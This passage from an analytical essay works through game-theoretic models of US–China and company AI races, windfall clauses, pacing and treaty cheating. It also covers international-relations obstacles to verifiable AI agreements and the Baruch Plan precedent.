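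Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modeled another way, in which competing companies pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner has pledged half, and every company values money given to those causes at 80 percent of money it keeps, enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56 because the gap between winning and losing is smaller. The leader that was 0.4 ahead then raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it would give away half its winnings, and the second company's rises from 0 to about 0.29.

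This arrangement is win-win in the strict sense. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from it when the race is most dangerous, though they acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to ignore its pledge.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption and give two states a simpler choice, to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races is more likely to win but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it does.

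Four quantities describe the situation. The *capability gap* is how far the leading state is ahead. The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0, when a state that loses safely does as well as the winner, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. The *cost of losing control*, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe victory, so if C is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as the victory is good. *Uncertainty*, σ, determines how easily the trailing state can still win. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

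Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, let s be the safety of a state that races (0.85), and let B be the boost it gets from racing, which is (1 − s)/σ. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W × q × (1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ W × q × s × (exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

With uncertainty at 0.1, these conditions become roughly C ≥ 5.2Wq − 1 and C ≥ 19.7Wq − 1, so it takes much more fear for a state to pause alone than to pause alongside others.

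The table applies these conditions to the case where the winner takes everything. In the right-hand column, the capability gap is 0.2, so the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The names of the four situations come from Roussel and colleagues.

| Cost of losing control | The two states are level | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
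| 2 | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) |
| 4 | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

Trust is again a stag hunt. Subversion is the newer and more worrying case. When C is 2, the leader can be careful because it still wins 62 percent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. But racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, even after accounting for the catastrophe it might cause. The leader's caution cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6 percent, and the remaining risk comes from the laggard.

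A large lead can help or hurt, depending on how afraid the two states are. If both are moderately afraid, it gives the laggard a reason to gamble. If both are more afraid, it means the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, which removes the danger of a race neither wanted.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what it would take for the laggard to cooperate. With C at 2, the laggard would also pause if a safe defeat were worth just over a third of a victory, instead of nothing. China's profits from MacAskill's shared project would fall far short of that, so his promise to respect China's sovereignty would have to make up the difference.

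More uncertainty also favors restraint, because states are less tempted to cut corners when luck might decide the race anyway. If σ doubles to 0.2, two evenly matched states will pause together once C reaches about 0.8, and once C reaches about 2.2, each will pause even if its rival races.

A state that pauses in this model can still build superintelligence and win, so the model fits slow, careful development better than a ban, despite the talk of a moratorium. The leader would need to be more frightened than these thresholds suggest to accept MIRI's halt, because it would be giving up a victory it expected.

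### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the prospect of a decisive military advantage from superintelligence is a reason for restraint, though a government might think it justifies almost any risk to get there first. They grant that superintelligence would give its owner this advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. But they argue that the advantage would bring much the same dangers that Kokotajlo cites in favor of Plan A: war with a rival about to lose, loss of control, and a threat to democracy at home.

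The prize and the danger grow together. Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent in their RAND model and list this as a limitation. If a bigger prize also brings a bigger chance of war or takeover, it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for racing.

*Against racing to AGI* describes two more dangers. Rapid disruptions could pile up until society collapsed, or people could gradually hand over power to AI and never get it back. The five dangers rest on different assumptions, so a skeptic about one should still take the others seriously. If each had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 percent.

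The same paper sets out some good replies from supporters of racing. If AI can cure diseases, people will die during a delay who could have been saved. Slowing all AI development could also slow safety work, because researchers may need to study advanced systems to learn how to control them, and may need to use them in that research.

The self-defeat argument is strongest when a government is choosing between a race and a deal, and weaker once its rival is already racing. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but argues that no opponent is certain to do so and that each country's conduct affects the other's. That is reasonable, although one country slowing down alone would not remove the danger of a preventive war, because a rival would fear a careful country on the verge of superintelligence nearly as much as a reckless one.

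### Keeping pace with safety

Real governments can change their minds. Abraham and colleagues also model two states that choose repeatedly between normal and accelerated development until AGI arrives. Each threatens to accelerate from then on if the other does so once. How well this threat works depends on how much time is left before AGI arrives.

Suppose coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, and accelerating alone raises a state's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, an average gain of 2.4. When each state chooses only once, both would accelerate if the shared risk from acceleration lowers each one's payoff by 1.5. Now suppose they choose repeatedly, and each gets 1 per round while neither accelerates, 0.8 if both do, and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, keeping a deal not to accelerate is worth 2.7 more than breaking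 it. If that chance is 70 percent, breaking the deal is worth about 0.2 more. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance fixed. If both governments could see it rising, each would expect the other to cheat eventually and would have less reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh's September model examines "pacing the frontier", an idea Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promoted that month. Two companies develop AI, and each can set its speed anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a speed g, between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the more advanced company's AI is at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed g, so that capability stays level with safety.

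A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at g(α − β). Racing together therefore buys extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β), and both companies prefer to pace together if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The *effective hazard* is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as the real risk, which may rise as the race goes on. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the hazard has to be at least 0.5. At 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 39 percent over the time a racing company takes to advance by one unit of capability, rather than over a year. One unit is a large advance, which would multiply the company's profit more than sevenfold if its rival stood still.

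Two companies can both prefer to pace together and still fail to do so, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In this model, pacing is an equilibrium whenever both companies prefer it, but only because each instantly sees what the other is doing. A company that speeds up gets a race instead of a head start, so it gains only if it preferred a race to pacing.

Racing can also be an equilibrium. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth and gets no relief from the rival's progress. Slowing down alone is therefore in a company's interest only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. At any hazard between 0.5 and 1, two companies that both want to pace can still end up racing, and neither can stop the race by itself.

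The next table uses the same example, with future profits discounted at a rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever capability is above safety. The last column comes from another version of the model, in which companies can hide their progress for a while.

| Effective hazard | Value to each of racing together | Value to each of pacing together | Equilibrium if progress is visible at once | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
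|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing | Any length |

AI companies keep new models private for some time before release, so a rival may learn of a sprint only after it has produced a lead. When the hazard is 0.9, pacing remains an equilibrium as long as companies can hide progress for no more than 0.61 units of time, which is long enough for a company that cheats to get about 0.3 ahead. When the hazard is 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. When the hazard is barely high enough to justify restraint, almost any secrecy makes pacing unsustainable. If there is any delay before rivals see each other's progress, racing is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard.

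Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators watch their internal work. Inspectors would do the same job for governments. But Fudenberg and Koh's model probably understates the danger of hidden systems, because it assumes that a system cannot cause a disaster until the company deploys it, and loss of control could begin inside a laboratory before deployment.

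Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), published in July, separates the speed of detection from trust. In this model each company can stop only once, for good, and its rival finds out after a random delay. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the rate of detection is below

rα / (λ − α + β)

where r is the discount rate and λ is the hazard while anyone is still advancing. In the paper's example this comes to 1/15, an average delay of 15 units of time, although a race would on average end in disaster after one. A company would be willing to stop first even if there were only a one in sixteen chance of its rival noticing before it was too late. It can tolerate such bad odds because it is patient and a safe future is worth a great deal to it.

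That calculation assumes that each company knows its rival is rational. The results are much worse if each suspects that the other will never stop, and here faster detection can do harm. Take a company in the same example that sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational:

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, two rational companies can still manage to stop together.
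- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, each would rather keep going and watch for the other to stop. Neither does, and the race always ends in disaster.
- If it takes less than about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

The exact figures don't matter much, since they depend on invented parameters. But a government with good intelligence could plausibly prefer to watch its rival stop first. Both sides would have less to gain from waiting if a treaty required them to slow down in small steps, with verification at each step.

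Waiting too long to start pacing is also a mistake. In the September model, with a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched companies would do better to pause until safety caught up only if they were no more than about 0.06 ahead of safety. Beyond that, they would rather keep racing, because during a pause their existing systems stay dangerous while their profits stop growing. *Racing to Ruin* has a similar result for dangers that persist after everyone stops. The companies' incentive to stop then depends on how fast the risk is still growing, and a company already facing a severe risk has little left to protect.

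These results need some care when applied to countries. Fudenberg and Koh think their September results might carry over to the United States and China, but the companies in their model lose only profits in a disaster. A government that counted its citizens' lives would find restraint easier to justify. Governments also care more than companies about their relative position, which has a less obvious effect. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, so that a rival's progress hurts more, the hazard needed for pacing falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because two companies that cancel out each other's gains have less reason to race together. In Armstrong's model, where teams cannot watch each other and respond, hostility always increases the danger. Whether two real governments could watch each other and respond would depend largely on verification.

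### The value of cheating first

Once a treaty is in force, a government has to ask what it would gain by secretly breaking it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a formula for this. Their subject is a proposed security processor, built into AI chips, that could prove to a foreign government what the chips had been doing. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 for each side, and assume that any cheating, once detected, starts an unrestricted race. Cheating pays if

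value of winning × (1 − chance of disaster) × first defector's chance of winning > 1

Suppose winning a race is worth 2 to a side, cooperating is worth 1, and losing or disaster is worth 0. A race has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster. If inspectors catch a cheating side almost at once, it has about a 50 percent chance of winning the race that follows if disaster is avoided. Cheating is then worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is less than cooperating, so the deal holds. If the side can hide its cheating long enough to raise that chance to 80 percent, cheating is worth 1.28 and the deal breaks. Cheating is worth more than cooperating once the chance of winning exceeds 62.5 percent.

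That point changes a lot if a government values victory more highly. The table shows how likely the first defector must be to win for cheating to be in its interest.

| Value of winning | 10% chance of disaster | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 83% | Never pays |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 5 | 22% | 25% | 33% |

Anything below 50 percent means that cheating pays even if inspectors catch it immediately. Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 and 10 percent, and conclude that a cheat would need odds of about three to one. But they also say that a government which valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put winning somewhere between 2 and 10. At 5, better inspections would not save the treaty unless the chance of disaster was above 60 percent. (Their paper also says that cheating never pays once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 divided by the value of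 winning. The correct figure is 1 minus that fraction, which is the same only when winning is worth 2.)

Aarne and Petrie assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, with both worth 0. They admit this is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 in the earlier example, cheating with a 50 percent chance of winning is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. A deal that held comfortably is now close to breaking down, even with instant detection.

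This seems to contradict the earlier models, in which a softer defeat encouraged restraint. The models differ in who benefits from a softer defeat. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses and loses also benefits, so pausing becomes less frightening. In Aarne and Petrie's, only a state that has ended up in a race can lose, so a softer defeat makes cheating less risky. A promise to share the benefits of AI therefore helps most if a country that breaks the agreement forfeits its share, which would not happen under open global investment.

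The models also differ on which country needs persuading. In Roussel's model it is the laggard, because the leader keeps its lead when both pause. Aarne and Petrie consider an equal agreement in which the leader gives up its lead, so the leader needs persuading. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning without a treaty, it expects 1.28 from a race and would refuse an equal share of 1, while the laggard expects only 0.32. They could still agree if the total of 2 can be split unequally, since both would gain if the leader took between 1.28 and 1.68. Plan A would shrink the American lead in compute, so the United States would be the country that needs persuading.

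Detection speed is also a reason to be careful about relying on chips that enforce the rules themselves. Each country can respond quickly to cheating under an agreement that only verifies conduct, because its own chips are unrestricted. If the chips block forbidden work, a country that bypassed the lock could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted, so the lock makes cheating harder but more rewarding. However, if an agreement that only verifies conduct collapses, every country's computing power is immediately available for the race.

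### Whose estimate of the danger?

Roussel and colleagues' estimate of 15 percent and Aarne and Petrie's of 10 percent both rest largely on surveys of AI researchers, apparently including the same 2023 survey. In that survey of 2,778 people, the median researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10 percent because the researchers were not asked to imagine a race without coordination, and because a government would consider a treaty only if it was already worried. Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent because they count permanent loss of control as well as extinction. These adjustments are sensible, but another author could defend 5 or 30 percent just as well.

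The differences are large enough to change the answer. Suppose winning is worth 2 and the first defector has a 60 percent chance of winning. With a 15 percent chance of disaster, cheating is worth 1.02 and the deal fails. With a 20 percent chance, which no survey can distinguish from 15 percent, cheating is worth 0.96 and the deal holds.

In Roussel's model, the same parameter sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. If the risk falls from 15 to 5 percent, level states must fear catastrophe more before they will pause together (the required C rises from 1.6 to 2.9), as expected. But they need less fear to pause against a racing rival (the required C falls from 8.9 to 5.2), because the rival's safer race is also slower. A real country might gain a lot of speed for little extra risk, or the reverse.

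The surveys also asked the wrong people, since these models depend on what the governments themselves believe. Most of the models assume that both governments share the same beliefs. Abraham and colleagues give both states the same view of the risks and benefits. Aarne and Petrie use one set of numbers for both sides, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work.

A deal can break down even if only one side thinks the risk of disaster is low enough to make cheating worthwhile. Say the first defector again has a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 2, and keeping the deal is worth 1 to each side, but Washington puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and Beijing at 5 percent. Cheating first is worth 1.14 to Beijing, so Beijing would gain by it. It is worth only 0.96 to Washington, which would rather keep the deal. But if Washington expects Beijing to cheat first,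 it faces a race that it values at only 0.64, so it would do better to cheat before Beijing does and may break the treaty first, even though it is more worried about disaster.

Roussel's thresholds give the same result for two evenly matched states. A government that rates the harm from losing control at 1 will race whatever its rival does. A rival that rates it at 5 would pause if the first government did, but it won't pause alone, so it races too. Only a government that rates the harm above about 8.9 would pause alone. This is why Abraham and colleagues want the two countries to share information until each knows that the other sees the danger, since it isn't enough for both to be alarmed if neither knows that the other is.

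Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is rising, and they have evidence. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, 61 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI threatened humanity's future, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks at Britain's AI safety summit that November. But much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. A treaty between two roughly equal powers depends on how much the less worried government fears losing control, and American polls are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping believes.

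## Why do rivals turn down deals that would benefit both?

Even if the United States and China agreed about the danger of advanced AI and both expected to gain from a deal, they might not sign one. Political scientists have debated such failures since the 1980s, mostly in relation to trade and nuclear weapons. They point to five obstacles: the rival may gain more, it may break its word once it is strong enough, the two sides may want different terms, inspections may reveal secrets, and politicians at home may refuse to approve the deal.

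### When the rival gains more

*Relative gains* are how much more or less a party gains than its rival. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) argued that optimists about international institutions had misunderstood how much relative gains matter. No world government protects countries from one another, so a country may turn down a profitable deal that would make a future enemy stronger.

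Suppose a deal would bring the United States 10 and China 6, and each side values it at its own gain minus a rivalry weight times the other side's gain.

| Rivalry weight | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| 0.8 | 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| 0.8, after the United States pays China 2 | 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 | 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 |

China refuses the deal once the weight passes 0.6. At a weight of 0.8, both sides would accept if the United States paid China between about 1.1 and 2.9. China values each unit of payment at 1.8, counting 1 for its own gain and 0.8 for its rival's loss. Protection from a shared catastrophe is a much weaker inducement because it benefits the rival equally, so each unit is worth only 0.2 to China. Each country would have to receive more than 10 units of protection for China to accept the original deal.

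A weight of 0.8 is severe. In Grieco's formula, it is equivalent to a country subtracting from its gain four times the gap between its partner's gain and its own. But an equal split leaves no gap to subtract, so even very hostile countries should accept one if they can divide the gains freely.

Duncan Snidal replied that the worry fades as the number of countries grows, because a country that rejects a deal with one rival may fall behind the others. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the argument instead of confronting it. Even if Snidal is right, his reply is less reassuring about AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest.

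Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traces countries' worry that a rival will gain more to the constraints they face, not to a taste for being ahead. A gap matters if the country that gains more could use its advantage against the other. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) adds that the two countries must also be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Fearon finds little evidence of such fears in the trade talks between the United States and Europe that Grieco studied. The negotiators bargained hard, apparently because they wanted more rather than because they expected threats.

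The fear is easier to justify with AI. Bucknall and colleagues warn that even joint safety research could help a rival catch up. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer but also more useful. A government might accept cash in exchange for a smaller share of the profits, but cash would not make up for much if the government fell behind in a technology that could decide a war.

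### A leader beyond punishment

A *commitment problem* arises when a party can't credibly promise to keep a deal that it would later gain from breaking. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates one version with two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of losing future cooperation can't restrain them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. A country that expects superintelligence to put it beyond its rival's reach has a similar reason to discount any threat of later punishment.

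Fearon's model shows how an expected shift in power can ruin a deal in advance. Suppose the United States and China are disputing something worth 1 a year, or 10 in total if each year counts for a tenth less than the one before. The winner of a war would take everything, but each side would lose 2 by fighting. Today their chances of winning are equal, so each can expect 5 − 2 = 3 from a war and 5 from splitting the prize equally forever.

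Now suppose that next year a new American AI will cut China's chance of winning to 10 percent. A war would then be worth 1 − 2 = −1 to China, so China would not fight, and the United States could demand everything. The most the United States can credibly offer today is all of this year's prize, worth 1. China does better by fighting now, although a permanent equal split would leave both countries better off than a war would.

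This can happen even if neither country is greedy or mistaken. In Fearon's account, the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. China would have the same reason to reject a deal in which America builds superintelligence first and shares the benefits afterward, though its alternative might be sabotage or a faster race instead of war.

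Fearon suggests that the rising country could limit its own strength or transfer some of it. In the example, the United States would have to keep China's chance of winning above about 42 percent, giving up most of its own expected advantage. Powell (2006) argues that a large, rapid shift in power is the mechanism behind all of Fearon's kinds of commitment problem. If China's chance fell by no more than 7 percentage points a year, the United States could always offer China enough of the current year's prize to make waiting worthwhile. The same fall to 10 percent would not provoke a war if it were spread over six years. This is a strong argument for slowing the most dangerous stage of AI development, even for a government that expects to win.

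Concessions can create the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. China could likewise use chips and algorithms it was given to strengthen its position in the next negotiation. Under Plan A the United States would be the declining side, giving up much of its lead in return for promises from a country that was catching up.

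*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any country develops it. Fearon is more cautious about historical cases. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army but also hoped Russia would back down, so he thinks fear of a rising rival made war more likely in combination with other causes.

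### Holding out for the better deal

Two governments that trust each other completely still have to choose among many possible agreements. Fearon's 1998 article models this as a waiting contest. Two versions of a deal are available, one better for each side, and both governments pay the cost of having no deal until one of them gives in. If d is the difference between the two versions, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no deal, and r is the rate at which both sides discount the future, the average wait is

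d / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d))

In this example, the deal produces 1 a year, split 0.7 to 0.3 in one version and 0.3 to 0.7 in the other, and each side loses 0.2 a year without it. The discount rate also covers the chance that events will make the deal irrelevant, so a low rate suits an agreement that both sides expect to last. The last column of the table uses Fearon's condition for enforcing a deal, with cheating worth 1.5 a year until the other side notices, after which cooperation ends forever.

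| Discount rate | Average wait for a deal | Longest delay in detecting cheating that the deal survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 8 months |
| 0.1 | 4 years | 3½ years |
| 0.02 | 20 years | 17 years |

A longer-lasting agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. Governments that expect to live with the terms for decades have more to gain by holding out for better ones. This is a problem for AI agreements, because many designs would settle who owns or controls superintelligence, perhaps permanently. The enforcement advantage is also weaker for AI, since a government that cheats successfully might never need to cooperate again.

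With a discount rate of 0.1, the wait for a deal falls from four years to two if each side's yearly loss without one rises from 0.2 to 0.7. It falls to about 20 months if the choice is between splits of 0.6 and 0.4. A deadline can also shorten the wait if both sides believe it. In the trade talks of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only when Congress was about to let the American president's negotiating authority expire.

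The model has limits. The two sides sometimes settle at once, and Fearon admits that theory gives no clear answer when they can propose any compromise. But the waiting contest resembles some real negotiations. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued against giving up bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Washington could reason the same way today about its lead in chips. If Beijing also thinks waiting favors it, as Kokotajlo suspects, both will wait.

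Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* also describes a tradeoff between the benefits of cooperation and each party's wish for the best terms. Fearon's model predicts that governments will bargain seriously only over deals they think they can enforce. Otherwise they will discuss verification, sign something vague or not negotiate at all, so under this model an absence of haggling is not a good sign.

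### Inspectors who see too much

Opening data centers to foreign inspectors would make an AI agreement much easier to enforce. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments often refuse such access. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they learned than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides in Coe and Vaynman's model would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could allow more inspection.

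Suppose a country gains 10 by cheating unnoticed and loses 5 if inspectors catch it. To deter cheating, inspectors then need at least a 67 percent chance of catching it. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 6 to the inspecting government, and that perfect inspections would reveal secrets worth 12 to that government, while less thorough inspections would reveal proportionately less. Once inspectors have more than a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, their government gains more by exploiting the secrets than by keeping the agreement, so no level of inspection can support a deal. But if a better design cut the value of the secrets revealed by perfect inspections from 12 to 8, that limit would rise to 75 percent, and any level between 67 and 75 percent would support a deal.

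The problem is worse when the inspected sites contain other secrets, and when the government controls the press and conceals much of what it does. China would therefore probably lose more than the United States from identical inspections. The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin has long argued that keeping its size secret helps a small nuclear force survive, and a country with fewer chips could make a similar argument about its data centers.

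A state that resists inspections can also look as if it is hiding weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also worried about spying. Fearon reports that he replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," when an American diplomat promised him that inspectors would not spy.

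*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the dilemma to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs. To check a run's size, inspectors might want to know how many chips a data center has, how they connect and how heavily the operator uses them. In the process, they could also learn how quickly the inspected country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do military work.

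*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better technology doesn't necessarily help arms control in general, and Daley thinks AI makes the problem more serious. An analyst could work out a laboratory's schedule by combining a series of harmless-looking reports with data on hiring, electricity use and supplies. A rival could also keep the reports and reanalyze them years later with better AI. Daley wants inspection systems that let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but calls it a conjecture that this would work against a hostile government. The chip-monitoring devices in Plan A would face the same test.

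Governments may also use monitoring as an excuse. American military leaders objected to arms deals in the 1950s, and again during the missile talks of around 1970, arguing that monitoring would be inadequate. Fearon notes that this was often a cover for disliking the terms. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it at the lowest cost, so its ambitions alone cannot explain why it rejects every deal. Their logic is sound, but they assume that the rival would concede superiority in a negotiation. If Beijing refuses an AI inspection, Washington will struggle to tell whether Beijing is protecting military secrets, hiding a violation or hoping for a better offer.

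### Winning approval at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game at two tables. Leaders bargain with each other at one table and with the people at home whose approval they need at the other. He called the agreements that could win approval in a country its *win-set*. A deal has to fall within both countries' win-sets.

In the earlier example of a prize worth 10, both countries gained if the stronger one received between 4 and 8. Suppose American senators will approve a deal only if the United States gets at least 6.5, and the officials whose support Xi needs insist on at least 4 for China. That leaves at most 6 for the United States, so either the senators or the Chinese officials would reject any deal.

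If the Chinese officials would settle for 3, a deal is possible, but only one that gives the United States between 6.5 and 7. A stubborn Senate can therefore win a president better terms. Putnam recognized this advantage. It gives both leaders a reason to exaggerate the opposition at home, and if both do, they may lose a deal they could have made.

An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block one. A president can avoid the vote by signing an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it more easily, which gives China less reason to make concessions that are hard to reverse. China has no comparable vote, but its security agencies and party leaders could still resist a deal that exposed their secrets or threatened their positions. Outsiders would find it harder to judge how strong that resistance was.

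Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition to deals mostly results from the monitoring dilemma. Hawks demand inspections strict enough to deter cheating, and the other country refuses because such inspections would expose too much. The test-ban talks of 1963 support this view in part. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not scientific results. The treaty the two countries eventually signed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

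The same could happen to a limit on AI training. Opponents could treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Satisfying them would require more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of spying. Daley describes this as a loop in which each obstacle makes the next one worse, so an agreement could become harder to reach even as monitoring technology improved.

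### Why each side distrusts the other

Chinese objections often concern American aims. Sheng, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, writes in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (2025) that both American parties now agree on suppressing China's rise in AI. He cites Biden's $53 billion program to strengthen American chipmaking as an attempt to contain China's AI industry, and he expects tensions over AI to stay intense under Trump. Bucknall and colleagues confirm part of this complaint, noting that Washington explicitly designed its chip export controls to protect an American advantage in AI. Someone in Beijing who shares Sheng's view could see a treaty limiting computing power as a stricter export control that China had agreed to enforce on itself.

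China has objected to freezing an unequal balance before. When the Trump administration asked it to join nuclear arms talks in 2020, Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. The United States had many times more warheads. It also has far more AI chips, so China would probably give the same answer to a proposal for equal percentage cuts or a freeze at present levels.

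American objections more often concern whether China would keep its word. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Three years later Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group also doubt that a halt would hold, but their concern is that either side might cheat.

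Inspections would address the American complaint better than the Chinese one, because they might show that China had no secret training run but could not show that the United States had stopped trying to hold China back. To show that, Washington would have to give up an advantage, such as by lifting an export control or accepting a limit on its own companies first, as Kokotajlo now recommends. Sheng proposes regular, openly transactional talks that begin with small steps, continue through other disputes and don't require trust in advance.

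### What money, technology and sequencing can fix

| Obstacle | Money | Technology | Sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival gains more | Can equalize gains, if both sides value what changes hands | Little help | Equal steps stop a large gap from opening |
| Power is shifting | Little help if payment comes later | Shared control over chips can keep the leader within reach | Slower development makes the shift easier to compensate |
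| Each side wants a different deal | Can split the difference | Little help | A short first agreement lowers the stakes |
| Inspections expose secrets | Little help | Can help, if it hides unrelated secrets | Begin with what satellites and spies can already check |
| Politicians refuse to approve | Can win over some opponents | Joint testing can discredit weak objections | Begin with steps that need no treaty |

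These remedies can work against one another. Compensating China with chips would narrow the gap in gains but also increase China's power in the next negotiation. A two-year agreement would be easier to conclude than a permanent one, but each side would lose less by cheating near its end. If governments wait for perfect verification technology, AI may improve so much that the leader no longer needs a deal.

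The commitment problem is the hardest to fix with money, because the promise to pay is itself in doubt. It is also the most urgent, because a deal becomes harder to reach as one country nears superintelligence. While each country can still hurt the other, a slower pace and some shared control over chips might be enough for a deal. If the United States were a few months from superintelligence, China would have little reason to accept a deal that didn't give it some power to shut the system down, and a US president who expected to win would be unlikely to offer that.

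## What happened when rivals were offered shared benefits in other fields?

Governments have often offered a share of something valuable in return for restraint. The offers have included atomic power, relief from sanctions, money for safer refrigerators and a place in the queue for vaccines. Intelsat did something similar among allies. Of five other attempts between enemies, or between countries competing for the same scarce goods, only two lasted.

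### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. The idea came from a group of State Department consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. Countries would give up their own dangerous atomic work. In return they would get fuel for power stations and research, and the authority would spread its plants around the world so that no one country would have all of them if the agreement broke down.

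The consultants did not think inspectors could police national atomic programs, so they wanted the authority itself to own everything dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now relies on the methods they rejected, according to a history page from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

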